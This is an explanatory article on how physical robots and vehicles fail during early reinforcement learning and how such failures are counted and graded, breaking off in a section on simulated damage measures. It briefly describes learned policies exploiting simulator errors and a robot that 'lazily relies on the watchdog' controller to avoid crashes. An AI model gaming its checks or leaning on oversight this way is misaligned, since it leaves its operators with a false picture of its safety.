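# Failures of robots and vehicles during early reinforcement learning, and how they are counted

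## Why robots fail early in trial-and-error learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get a higher total over time. Researchers have used the method to build programs that beat the best human players at Go and drones that outfly human champions in races. Most of the errors those systems made while learning happened inside a computer, where a bad move does no damage. A physical robot, drone or car that makes the same sort of error can snap a leg, burn out a motor or hit someone nearby. A training failure is a harmful event of this kind that happens while the machine is still learning, before anyone puts the finished version to work.

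### One robot and the basic terms

*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-legged, 1.2 kg robot that researchers can assemble in a few hours and connect to an ordinary computer. Several times a second, the computer reads 24 numbers from the robot: the angle and speed of each of its eight joints, the rotation and acceleration of its body, and the direction it should walk. These numbers represent the measurable part of the robot's state. Worn gears and a dusty floor also matter, but the robot has no sensors for them. The computer then sends back an action, which here is a target position for each joint. An overhead camera measures how far the robot has moved in the right direction since the last step, and that distance is the reward.

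The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns a state into an action. Learning changes the policy to increase the expected sum of future rewards. Many algorithms also use a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow a given action in a given state, and they adjust the policy to favor actions with high estimates. Exploration means trying actions whose results are not yet known.

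Most experiments divide training into episodes. In *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm and a small race car acted for 250 steps at a time and a four-legged robot for 1,000, after which a person put the machine back at a starting position. The Open Ant robot trains without episodes. When it crosses the edge of a circle 30 cm in radius, the rewarded direction flips, so the robot has to walk back to keep earning reward and nobody needs to carry it. It learned to walk from scratch this way in about an hour.

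### Why the early stretch is the worst

At the start of training the policy is close to random, and some algorithms begin with completely random actions. The standard version of Soft Actor-Critic, one of the two algorithms that Lupu and colleagues ran, sends 5,000 random commands before learning begins. They cut this to 2,000, or about four minutes of random movement, partly because random actions could damage the robot, and the change did not impair learning.

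The value function is also unreliable at first, because it can only be accurate where the robot has data, and there is hardly any. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2021) describes how a poor policy prolongs this period. It produces almost only failed attempts, but a value function needs both good and bad attempts to learn to rank actions. For a grasping robot, the team used a hand-written routine to collect the early data. It succeeded only 15 to 30% of the time, but that was enough to get started. Their rule of thumb was to let the learned policy collect data only once it had passed about 20% success. The final policy succeeded 96% of the time.

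On top of this, the designers add noise on purpose, since a robot that always takes the action it currently rates best may never find a better one. The usual recipe, as Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, write it, is

$$a_t = \mu(s_t) + \epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

where $\mu(s_t)$ is the action that the policy picks in state $s_t$ and $\epsilon_t$ is a fresh random draw at every step. Because each draw is independent of the last, the commands jump back and forth. That is harmless in simulation. On a robot neck that moves by pulling on tendons, Raffin and colleagues had to stop the run early because the noise was damaging the tendons and would have broken them.

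Smoother noise can reduce wear on a robot, but it can also make the robot more likely to reach places where it should not be. López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to... Red?*, drove a simulated arm with noise alone and compared independent draws ("white" noise) with draws that change slowly over time ("red" noise). Red noise reduced jerk, their measure of abrupt changes in the commands, 19-fold. But the average furthest distance that the gripper strayed from its start grew from 24.5 to 61.4 cm, and noise of this kind can push a robot against the limits of its workspace. Over full training runs on four simulated tasks, red noise cut jerk to about a third without slowing learning on average, so the trade-off looks worthwhile.

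There are good reasons to expect failures to cluster early, but this is only a tendency. Lupu and colleagues saw occasional runs in which a robot had already learned to walk, then its performance dropped almost to zero and recovered. They could not determine the cause. They also had to untangle the robot from its cables more often with Soft Actor-Critic than with the simpler algorithm, which produced a slower gait, and a robot that moves more has more chances to fail.

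### What goes wrong, and what it costs

The failures that researchers report or plan for fall into five rough kinds:

- Falls. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, define a fall as a loss of balance that ends the episode. A simulator can undo one with a reset, and hardware cannot.
- Collisions, with obstacles or with the robot's own body. An arm that starts from random joint angles hits itself often. According to *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), a single such hit is unlikely to break anything, but hundreds can wear out the gearboxes, because each motor keeps pushing for a while before it registers that it is stuck.
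- Overload and wear, which need no dramatic event at all. The Open Ant wore holes in its own feet. In the experiments behind *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020), random exploration meant tightening screws and sometimes replacing motors.
- Leaving the work area. A walking robot reaches the end of the floor or the edge of the camera's view, or an arm throws the object it is practising with out of reach. Often nothing breaks, but training stops.
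- Contact with people. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as the clearest case of an unacceptable error: a robot that works around humans should never injure them while it explores.

Failures can cause damage, lost time and injury, and the same kind of failure can have different consequences. A fall onto a soft mat may waste only a few seconds, while the same fall onto concrete may break one of the robot's legs. If the robot is heavy and someone is standing beside it, injury to that person is the greater concern. Some damage can be repaired quickly. When one of the Open Ant's legs broke during a run, the team repaired it within ten minutes and carried on.

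Lost time can decide whether an experiment is feasible, but it is easy to overlook because nothing looks broken. Ibarz and colleagues recall two projects in which people reset the scene by hand after each trial. Both ended with fewer than 1,000 trials and a few hours of data because the resetting began to give those people back pain.

### Putting safety into the mathematics

The Open Ant's reward counts only progress, so a fall lowers it only by the progress that the robot loses while lying on the floor. One obvious fix is to subtract a penalty for each unsafe step, but Ray and colleagues point out that a designer cannot tell in advance which penalty gives the desired level of safety. The robot learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too large.

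They recommend keeping safety apart from the task, in what researchers call a constrained Markov decision process. With a single safety limit it reads

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Lupu and colleagues did not train their robot this way, but suppose someone did, in episodes of 1,000 steps. Then:

- $\pi$ is the policy, the rule that picks the eight joint positions.
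- $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the distance walked in the right direction.
- $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$, say 1 if the body tilts past a chosen angle and 0 if it does not.
- $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over many episodes under that policy, since noise and small differences in the floor make each one come out differently.
- $d$ is the limit that a person chooses. With $d = 5$, the robot may spend five steps per episode, on average, tilted too far.

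A step with cost 1 is a constraint violation but not necessarily a failure, because a robot can tilt too far and catch itself. Designers can set several limits at once, each with its own cost. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, list temperature, contact force, battery level and the speed of an arm's tip as candidates for limits.

The formula limits only the average number of violations per episode. An average of five can come from a hundred episodes with five violations each, or from ninety-nine clean episodes and one with five hundred. Some researchers therefore use stricter variants, which limit the probability of a high total or the expected number of violations in every state.

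The formula also defines which policies are acceptable but not how to reach one. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also propose tracking the cost rate over the whole of training. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that several well-known methods break the constraints during training yet end with a policy that satisfies them. That is fine for a simulated robot, but on a physical one the violations during training have real consequences.

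Daneshmand and colleagues set no budget for falls. They think a budget suits problems where some failures are tolerable, whereas falls on hardware should be as rare as possible. That seems right for a heavy robot near people, but less obviously right for a 1.2 kg robot with replaceable plastic legs.

### Simulation first, hardware second

The most effective way to avoid early failures on a robot is to do the early learning off the robot. In most existing systems, learning happens entirely in a simulator or on a fixed set of recorded demonstrations, according to As and colleagues, who describe exploration from scratch on hardware as unsafe and wasteful. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) attributes this practice to scarce real-world data and the consequences of harmful actions.

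Robots also fail early because learning can take so many samples. Popular algorithms can need billions, according to *SLAC* (2025). At one action every 0.12 seconds, the Open Ant's pace with Soft Actor-Critic, a billion samples would take nearly four years of continuous walking. Modern simulators run thousands of robots in parallel, faster than real time, according to the survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025).

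The same survey explains why this is not enough. Simulators usually treat robot parts as perfectly rigid and simplify friction and contact. They rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under load, leaving the motors weaker than in simulation. They leave out most wear and replace people with simple figures that follow preset motions. A policy may learn to depend on these errors. In early tests with the Open Ant, Lupu and colleagues found policies that scored well in simulation by jittering the feet very fast, which slid the robot forwards in simulation but not on a real floor. After they corrected the simulator, every policy they transferred to the robot could make it walk in the right direction, but the one that ranked first in simulation came sixth on hardware.

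Some learning therefore still takes place on the robot itself. This is usually because simulators handle the task badly, especially when it depends on contact or camera images, or because the robot changes as it ages. Ibarz and colleagues mention walking policies that stopped working within weeks because the robot's mechanics had drifted. *SLowRL* (Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues, 2026) describes the current ideal as learning the broad skill in massively parallel simulation and then fine-tuning it on the physical robot. Ray and colleagues had expected a larger shift towards training directly in the real world, because interaction with people is so hard to simulate. Judging by what As and colleagues report, such training is not yet standard practice.

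Fine-tuning also brings back a version of the early-failure problem, because a value function that was accurate in the simulator becomes inaccurate on the robot. This can lead to the "downward spiral" that As and colleagues describe. The value function overrates some action, the next update makes the policy favour it, and the robot ends up in even less familiar states, where the estimates are worse still. A robot that arrived with a decent policy can unlearn it this way.

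Their remedy is to update the value function $M$ times before each policy update. If each update of the value function multiplies its error by a factor $q < 1$, only $q^M$ of the error remains to distort the policy. They used $M = 20$ and smaller policy updates. This gave steady improvement on all three of their physical robots, while a version that updated both the value function and the policy at every step failed to improve.

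Better estimates do not stop a fall that has already begun, so many teams add a separate recovery controller. It takes over when the robot leaves a region that its designers consider safe, for instance by tilting too far, and steers it back to a safe posture such as standing. Designers define that region cautiously, so the controller intervenes far more often than the robot would have fallen, as Daneshmand and colleagues note in *SafeExplorer*. The number of interventions therefore can't be used as a count of failures.

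## How failures are counted during training

Suppose a four-legged robot tips over twice in one training episode and lies on its side for 50 steps each time. A researcher could correctly report 100 failures by counting unsafe steps, two by counting falls, or one by counting failed episodes. To interpret a failure count, a reader needs to know its unit, its exposure (the amount of training it covers), and whether it includes all failures during learning or only those in separate test runs.

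### Units and exposure

What counts as one failure often depends on when an episode ends. Daneshmand and colleagues end the episode at a fall, so each failed episode is one fall. Their simulated Go1, a commercial four-legged robot, has fallen when its body is lower than 22 cm or higher than 65 cm, or when it rolls or pitches by more than 60 degrees. Running out of time doesn't count as a failure. They also used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Its standard version never ends an episode early, so they had to add limits on its height and pitch before they could count falls.

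Researchers who count failures by episode also disagree about which episodes are failures. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) counts any episode with at least one penalised step. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) counts an episode only if its total cost exceeds the limit. If the limit is 25 and each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, an episode with 20 unsafe steps is a failure only under the first rule. Neither rule measures severity, such as how many unsafe steps came in a row or how fast the robot hit something.

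Measuring falls per hour instead of per step can reverse a comparison between robots. Daneshmand and colleagues trained Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, for 8 million steps and Go1 for 16 million. But a step lasts 0.05 seconds on Ant and 0.01 seconds on Go1, so Ant got about 111 hours of simulated time and Go1 only 44. With their method, Ant fell an average of 866 times per run and Go1 830 times. Ant therefore fell about twice as often as Go1 per million steps (108 falls against 52), but Go1 fell more than twice as often as Ant per simulated hour (19 against 8). Hours seem the more useful denominator for planning a hardware trial, because people supervise robots by the hour.

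The count also depends on when it starts. Ant's recovery controller had to be trained first, and Ant fell 17,723 times during that training. If the count starts with the main training, Ant fell 43 times less often than it did with a standard algorithm and no recovery controller. If the count includes the recovery controller's training, the reduction is only twofold. Daneshmand and colleagues report both figures. They argue that the earlier falls can happen in simulation or in a controlled rig, where they do little damage, and that one recovery controller can serve many training runs. If the earlier falls are spread over 40 runs, the reduction is 29-fold. The argument is fair, but it depends on the recovery controller being reused.

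### Training experience or separate test runs

Ray and colleagues recommend that a safety measure cover all of the learner's actual experience rather than its behaviour in separate tests. There is little alternative on hardware because, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out, real systems do not have separate environments for training and evaluation. A fall during a test can also damage a robot as much as a fall during training.

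In simulation, many researchers use test runs to count failures, sometimes for good reasons. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines safety during learning as a limit on the expected cost of every policy that the robot runs. A single episode is not enough to measure an expected cost, so the experiments average the cost over several separate evaluation runs at each training episode. This is a sensible way to check a theorem about expected cost, but it does not count the violations that happened during training. If the test runs leave out exploration noise, they may well look safer than the training did.

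Other counts deliberately leave out early training. *CSPO* (2026) defines violation frequency as the fraction of training epochs (batches of episodes) in which the average cost is above the limit, but counts only those after the first 30% of training. The paper is mainly about how quickly an algorithm gets back under the limit after drifting over it, and early violations would distract from that. But the first 30% may matter most to anyone who wants to know what training would do to a physical robot.

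### The Safety Gym measures

In 2019 Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves through a cluttered area to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. Along the way it has to avoid things like fragile vases and moving objects. They track three quantities throughout each training run:

- *Episodic return*, the average sum of rewards in an episode.
- *Episodic cost*, the average sum of costs in an episode. This is the quantity that the safety limit $d$ applies to.
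- *Cost rate*, all the cost collected in training divided by the number of training steps.

With $c_t$ as the cost at step $t$ and $N$ as the number of steps so far, the cost rate is

$$\rho_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} c_t$$

Episodic return and episodic cost describe the policy at one point in training. Two runs can finish with the same values after very different numbers of accidents, so the cost rate is needed as well.

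Ray and colleagues call their choice of cost rate, rather than total cost, "nonobvious and potentially controversial", and they give several reasons for it. A lower cost rate means that fewer unsafe things happened. It allows rough comparisons between runs of different lengths, which totals do not. It includes every unsafe step instead of only those in excess of the limit, and they prefer this because equal sums of cost usually carry equal risk. It also has a simple relation to the limit. If the average episode lasts $T_{\text{ep}}$ steps, then the average training episode stayed within the limit exactly when

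$$\rho_c\, T_{\text{ep}} \le d$$

If episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25 per episode, an agent that stays within the limit has a cost rate of at most 0.025, or one unsafe step in 40.

They also concede two weaknesses. One is that a much longer run can average away a bad start. Suppose a robot falls 100 times in its first 100,000 steps and each fall costs 1, giving a cost rate of 0.001 per step. If it then trains for another 900,000 steps without falling, the cost rate drops to 0.0001, although the extra training prevented none of the 100 falls and repaired none of the damage. A lower cost rate therefore means fewer unsafe events only if the runs are equally long. The easy fix is to compare runs at the same number of steps and report the total cost alongside the rate.

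Plotting the rate over time also helps if the plot shows recent training separately. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots both a rolling violation rate, which covers only a recent window, and a cumulative average since the start. The rolling rate shows short bursts of violations when the learner meets unfamiliar conditions. The cumulative curves for the different methods move closer together as training goes on. In the example above, a rolling rate over 100,000 steps would fall from 0.001 to zero by step 200,000, while the cumulative rate would still be 0.0005.

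The other weakness concerns instability. A run whose cost swings up and down can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and Ray and colleagues agree that the unstable run is clearly worse. One way to pick this up is to count only the cost above the limit. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a newer and much faster set of simulated safety tasks, do this with a measure that they call cumulative violation:

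$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat{C}(t) - d,\ 0\big)\,dt$$

Here $\hat{C}(t)$ is the episodic cost after $t$ steps of training, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. A value of 0.5 means that the cost exceeded the limit by an average of 50% over training. Tomilin and colleagues added the measure because tables of final performance do not show this overshoot. On one task, in which a humanoid robot had a speed limit, three of the four methods they compared this way broke the limit during training, but all four satisfied it at the end.

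Three imaginary runs show how far the measures can disagree. Each has episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25.

| Unsafe steps per episode | Cost rate | Episodes with any unsafe step | Episodes over the limit | CumViol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 throughout | 0.025 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Long stretches of 0 and of 50, in equal parts | 0.025 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 250 for the first tenth of training, then 0 | 0.025 | 10% | 10% | 0.9 |

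The runs have the same cost rate. The run with the bad start has the highest cumulative violation but the smallest share of episodes with any unsafe step. The rule in *CSPO* would give it a perfect score, because counting starts only after its violations have ended.

The right measure depends on what an unsafe step does to the machine. If every unsafe step wears down a gearbox a little, the three runs did the same damage and the cost rate describes them correctly. If harm begins only past the limit, as with a motor that can take some heat, the excess is the better measure. However, counting only the excess gives the steady run a score of zero, although it had as many unsafe steps as the others.

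### A separate count for each limit

In their experiments, Ray and colleagues fold all safety requirements into one cost. A step costs 1 if the robot does anything unsafe, whatever it was, even though Safety Gym also provides a separate cost for each kind of hazard. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues think a single total is a good overall summary, but they propose keeping a separate count for each constraint as well. With $K$ constraints, the result is a list of $K$ numbers:

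$$J^{\text{safety}}(\pi) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{T} c_1(s_i,a_i),\ \ldots,\ \sum_{i=1}^{T} c_K(s_i,a_i)\right)$$

where $c_j(s_i,a_i)$ is 1 if the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ breaks constraint $j$, and 0 otherwise. They consider it essential to watch how these numbers change, both during training and once the system is running.

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), a follow-up, names each constraint. A simulated four-legged robot has four: joint angles, joint speed, whether its body is upright, and the force on its feet. Two such robots could each break a constraint 500 times in different ways. One might move a joint too fast 495 times and not be upright for 5 steps, while the other moves a joint too fast 200 times and is not upright for 300 steps. Their totals match, but the first robot mostly needs slower motors, while the second can't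 stay upright.

Adding separate counts can also count one mishap twice. A robot lying on its side with a bent leg may break both the upright and joint-angle constraints in the same step. That adds 2 to the sum of the separate counts but only 1 to the cost that Ray and colleagues use.

Every count of this type also depends on the chosen limit. The follow-up's software has a single setting between 0 and 1 that makes the constraints harder or easier to satisfy, so the same behaviour can produce many violations or hardly any. Violations can be counted only if someone has specified the constraint, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that the people who run real systems often take safety constraints for granted and never specify them.

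### Falls-to-success

A robot that stands still throughout training has a cost rate of zero but learns nothing. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore measure *falls-to-success*, the number of training falls before the policy first reaches a level of reward chosen to show that the robot can do its task.

A run counts as a success only if the moving average of its reward, taken over a window of about 5% of training, reaches the threshold and stays there for a whole window. This prevents a lucky episode from counting as success. If crossing the threshold once were enough, the standard algorithm would have succeeded in all ten of its runs on Go1 instead of five.

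Daneshmand and colleagues treat runs that never succeed as *right-censored*, a term from statistics for cases where observation stops before the event happens. If a run ends after 12,000 falls without success, its falls-to-success is unknown but at least 12,000. Such a run counts as unsolved in the success rate and is included in a lower bound that covers all runs. Leaving these runs out would make methods that usually fail look better than they are. Scoring them by their total number of falls would be worse, because a policy that never learns and never falls would score zero and look the safest.

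The average number of falls before success covers only the successful runs, so it has to be read together with the share of runs that succeed. A method that averages 5 falls but succeeds in only one run out of ten is not obviously better than one that averages 20 and succeeds every time.

The result also depends on the threshold, so they report it at seven thresholds per robot. For HalfCheetah, they took their main threshold from the standard version of the robot, which never falls, and it was higher than the average final reward of every method they compared. They kept it anyway, reasoning that moving a threshold after seeing an unflattering result defeats the purpose of having a fixed one. That seems right, and the other six thresholds make up for most of the drawback of keeping it.

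Falls-to-success omits falls after the first success, and there can be many. With the paper's method, Go1 fell about 154 times before it first succeeded and 830 times over the whole run. Most of the falls therefore came after the first success, contrary to the usual expectation that failures cluster early. One likely reason is that the safe region grew during training, so the recovery controller took over later, when the robot was closer to falling. Anyone who plans to keep training a robot after it first succeeds also needs the total number of falls.

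All of these counts also vary between repeats of the same experiment, because the random draws differ. One of the comparison methods that Daneshmand and colleagues ran on HalfCheetah averaged 1,298 falls, with a standard deviation of 2,492. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval, averaged over reward and cost, shrank from about ±90% of the average with two runs to ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, three runs happened to agree so closely that their interval was narrower than the one from 20 runs. A fall count from a single run on hardware is therefore weak evidence about the algorithm, even if the researchers counted every fall correctly.

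### How interventions hide failures

Intervention counts can overstate failures, while crash counts can leave out failures that a supervisor caught in time. Suppose a person supervises a small car while it learns to drive and grabs the controls 40 times in a day, and the car never crashes. The record shows 40 interventions and no crashes, whether the supervisor prevented 40 crashes or the car would have been fine every time.

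To tell these cases apart, someone has to work out what would have happened without the takeover. Developers of self-driving cars do this after the fact. RAND, an American research organisation, described in 2016 how they can analyse each incident to assess what the car would have done on its own and whether a crash would have followed. The accuracy of this assessment depends on how well they model the car and everyone around it.

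A more direct method is to run the monitor without letting it act. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) reports such a test on a robot policy that had finished learning. In 400 attempts at four tasks, the policy failed 208 times, and the monitor raised the alarm each time. It also raised the alarm in 18% of the successful attempts, where the robot recovered without help. If every alarm had led to a takeover, there would have been about 243 interventions, about 35 of them needless.

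This ratio does not carry over well to other settings. With the same policy and the same type of monitor, the share of successful attempts with a false alarm was 3% on one task and 37% on another. The policy also changes during training, so the ratio probably drifts within a single run. The test works only if failures are allowed to happen, which is acceptable for a robot that fails to finish its task in time but not for a drone about to hit a wall.

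Interventions can also fail. For Ant, 8.7% of the recovery controller's interventions ended in a fall, compared with 0.2% for HalfCheetah. Interventions lasted an average of 159 steps on Ant and 5 on HalfCheetah. The recovery controller was in charge for about 28% of Ant's training steps. A fall count from such a run measures the policy and the recovery controller together, and is little evidence of how safe the policy would be alone.

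A robot can learn to rely on its fallback controller. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues accept that a real system may have such a controller but think that nobody should explicitly rely on it. The 2020 follow-up adds that the learner has to know about the constraints, or it may settle on solutions that "lazily rely on the watchdog". Such a robot could head for a wall every time and still hardly ever crash during training, because the controller would intervene. An intervention count that stayed high while the crash count stayed low would reveal this. In simulation, one can also switch the controller off after training and count the falls, as Daneshmand and colleagues did.

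### What zero failures can show

Training runs on hardware are short, so a team may well see no failures. The failure rate could still be above zero, and a simple formula shows how high it could be.

Assume that failures happen independently at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is then

$$P(\text{no failures in } T) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

A high rate makes a clean record unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives satisfies

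$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

If a robot runs without failing, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about three divided by the number of hours it ran. After one hour without a failure, the limit is three failures per hour, because a robot that averages three failures an hour has a probability of $e^{-3}$, or about 5%, of getting through a given hour without one. To support a claim of less than one failure in ten hours, a team would need 30 hours without a failure.

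The same rule works for separate trials. If none of $n$ trials fails and $n$ is larger than about 30, the upper limit on the probability of failure per trial is about $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who report complication rates of zero. For the robot monitor that missed none of 208 failures, the rule gives an upper limit of 1.4% on the miss rate. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* states 2%, which fits a stricter convention that allows only a 2.5% chance of error and replaces the 3 with 3.7.

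Under the rule of three, showing that a serious failure is rare takes a very large amount of testing without one. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* describes RAND's calculation that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This is the same formula, since 3 divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million.

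During training, however, the assumption of a constant rate is false. Each update changes the policy, so one clean hour may be the record of hundreds of slightly different policies, and the latest of them may have been in control for only a few seconds. If the rate is $\lambda(t)$ at time $t$, the probability of a clean record becomes

$$P(\text{no failures in } T) = \exp\left(-\int_0^T \lambda(t)\,dt\right)$$

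and the same reasoning limits only the *average* rate over the hour to three failures. It puts hardly any limit on the rate at the end. A robot that was perfectly safe for 59 minutes and then, after a bad update, began to fail at a rate of 180 times an hour would still have a 5% chance of a clean record. Even this version is too generous, because what the robot experiences affects what it learns, so the rate itself depends on which accidents have happened so far.

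The simple formula is still useful for catching claims that are too strong. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system safety mailing list, a contributor agrees with the safety researcher Phil Koopman that the assumption of unchanging conditions is normally wrong, but would still check claims against it, because a claim that fails even under the best possible conditions is certainly overoptimistic. One hour without a failure can't support a claim of one failure in ten hours even if the policy never changed, so it can't support that claim for a policy that changed.

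A team can restore a constant failure rate in two ways. It can freeze the policy and test it for a long time, which gives a valid limit for that policy but not for the training that produced it. Or it can treat each complete training run as one trial and repeat the whole procedure from scratch. This gives a limit for training, but runs are expensive and the limit falls slowly. For small $n$, the exact 95% upper limit after $n$ runs without failure is the $p$ that solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. After ten such runs, the probability that the next run contains at least one failure could still be as high as 26%.

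## How the severity of a failure is measured

Most failure counts add 1 for each unsafe step, whether a drone brushes a curtain or flies into a wall at full speed. A robot trained to minimize this count has no incentive to prefer the milder failure, and it may even learn to accept one severe crash to avoid ten scrapes, because that lowers the count. Grading failures by severity would fix this, but it requires first deciding what to measure.

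### Speed at impact

For a machine that moves around, an obvious choice is its speed when it hits something. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, trained drones and a toy-scale car to avoid obstacles, with a collision cost of

$$C_{\text{coll}} = \lambda_{\text{coll}}\,\lVert v\rVert^2$$

where $v$ is the robot's velocity and $\lambda_{\text{coll}}$ is a weight that the designer chooses. The kinetic energy of a moving object is $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, so for any one robot this cost is proportional to the energy it carries into the crash.

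Suppose a car crashes ten times at 0.3 m/s in one training run and once at 1.2 m/s in another. The first run has ten times as many crashes, but the second is worse when severity is measured by summing the squared crash speeds, which gives 10 × 0.09 = 0.9 for the first run and 1.44 for the second. By this measure, one crash at 1.2 m/s is as severe as 16 crashes at 0.3 m/s.

Kahn and colleagues wanted the robot to make its early mistakes slowly. Before each move, a planner compares a fixed set of manoeuvres. A neural network estimates from the camera image how likely each one is to end in a collision, and the planner multiplies that probability by the collision cost. The team trained several copies of the network on different random samples of the data, and where the copies disagree, the planner uses a higher probability:

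$$\tilde{P} = L\Big(\mathbb{E}[f] + \lambda_{\text{std}}\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}[f]}\Big), \qquad L(y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-y}}$$

Here $f$ is the copies' raw score, $L$ converts a score into a probability, and $\lambda_{\text{std}}$ sets how cautious the robot is. An average score of −2 means a 12% chance of collision. If the copies' scores also have a standard deviation of 2 and $\lambda_{\text{std}}$ is 1, the planner uses 50% instead and favors driving slowly much more.

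The car was a tenth of full size and had switches on its front that registered each collision. It learned for about 15 minutes with a target speed of 1.2 m/s and was free to hit things at full speed. The version with the uncertainty term had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s than the version without it. By the end, both versions completed almost 70% of their attempts without a collision. The team ran each version only twice, so the 13% difference is weak evidence that the term reduces high-speed crashes.

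The results for a real drone, based on five runs per version, look stronger. The cautious version had substantially fewer collisions, especially fast ones, although it was worse at reaching the target speed. But a human pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the algorithm treated each takeover as a collision. Many of the drone's "crash speeds" are therefore probably the speeds at which the pilot took over.

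In tests with their simulated drone, raising $\lambda_{\text{coll}}$ without the uncertainty term did not make training safer. A likely reason is that a network that has never seen some obstacle may assign almost no probability to a collision with it, and a large cost multiplied by almost zero is still small. Including severity in the cost therefore helps only if the robot can estimate when a severe failure is likely.

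For the simulated drone, Kahn and colleagues also plotted how many training crashes happened at or above each speed. This seems better than a single sum, because readers can decide for themselves which speeds are dangerous. In a sum, enough gentle bumps count as much as a wreck, which is wrong for a rigid plastic shell that survives any bump below some speed and cracks above it.

Speed also doesn't account for the robot's mass or what it hit, so hitting a cushion scores the same as hitting a concrete pillar at the same speed. An arm that presses slowly into a table scores almost nothing, even if it keeps pressing until a motor burns out.

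### How long the violation lasts

The pressing arm suggests measuring duration. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure called *expected maximum consecutive cost steps*, or EMCC. It takes three steps to calculate:

1. In each episode $\tau$, find the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps, $d_\tau^{\max}$, and divide it by the length of the episode, $l_\tau$.
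2. In each batch $D$ of episodes that the robot collects between updates, keep the highest of these values.
3. Average the results over all batches.

$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau}\right]$$

Suppose two runs each have five episodes of 1,000 steps. In one run the robot makes 100 separate one-step contacts per episode, and in the other it makes a single 100-step contact per episode. Both runs have a total cost of 500 and the same cost rate, but the EMCC is 0.001 for the run with brief contacts and 0.1 for the run with long ones.

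Eckel and colleagues think that long violations are usually more harmful and that a robot learns more from brief ones, because it finds the boundary by touching it and backing off. They tested their measure, EMCC, partly on Circle2D, a simulated task where the goal is to move a point close to the centre of a circle without entering the circle. On the hardest version, the algorithms CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate, 0.11. In the last third of training, however, CPO had an EMCC of 0.20 and WCSAC 0.50, so WCSAC's worst violations lasted much longer.

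EMCC is sensitive to batch size, since the longest stretch in ten episodes will usually be longer than the longest stretch in one. CPO collected ten episodes per batch on this task and WCSAC one. This put CPO at a disadvantage, so batch size does not explain its better score. On another task, the algorithm SAC-Lag had about twice the cost rate of TRPO-Lag (0.33 against 0.17) but a much lower EMCC in the last third of training (0.21 against 0.58). This comparison is less convincing because SAC-Lag collected one episode per batch and TRPO-Lag 20, which may explain part of the gap in EMCC.

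A robot that has settled on an unsafe shortcut can also have a low EMCC. On three versions of Circle2D, TRPO-Lag learned to cut straight through the forbidden circle, taking about nine unsafe steps per episode when the limit was five. It still had the lowest EMCC late in training, because a straight path crosses the circle quickly. Eckel and colleagues advise reading EMCC alongside the episodic cost, which shows the unsafe steps.

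Dividing by episode length stops a robot from looking safe merely because its episodes end early. But a motor overheats after a certain number of seconds, whatever share of the episode that is, so the longest violation in seconds would be more useful for hardware. EMCC also doesn't measure force, so a robot that leans lightly on a wall for 100 steps scores the same as one that presses hard against it for just as long.

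### Damage to objects and to the robot

In simulation, researchers can try to calculate the damage itself. In *OOPSIEVERSE*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) built an add-on for two simulators of household robots. The robot and every object start with a health of 100, which can fall at each time step. An object with several parts has the health of its most damaged part.

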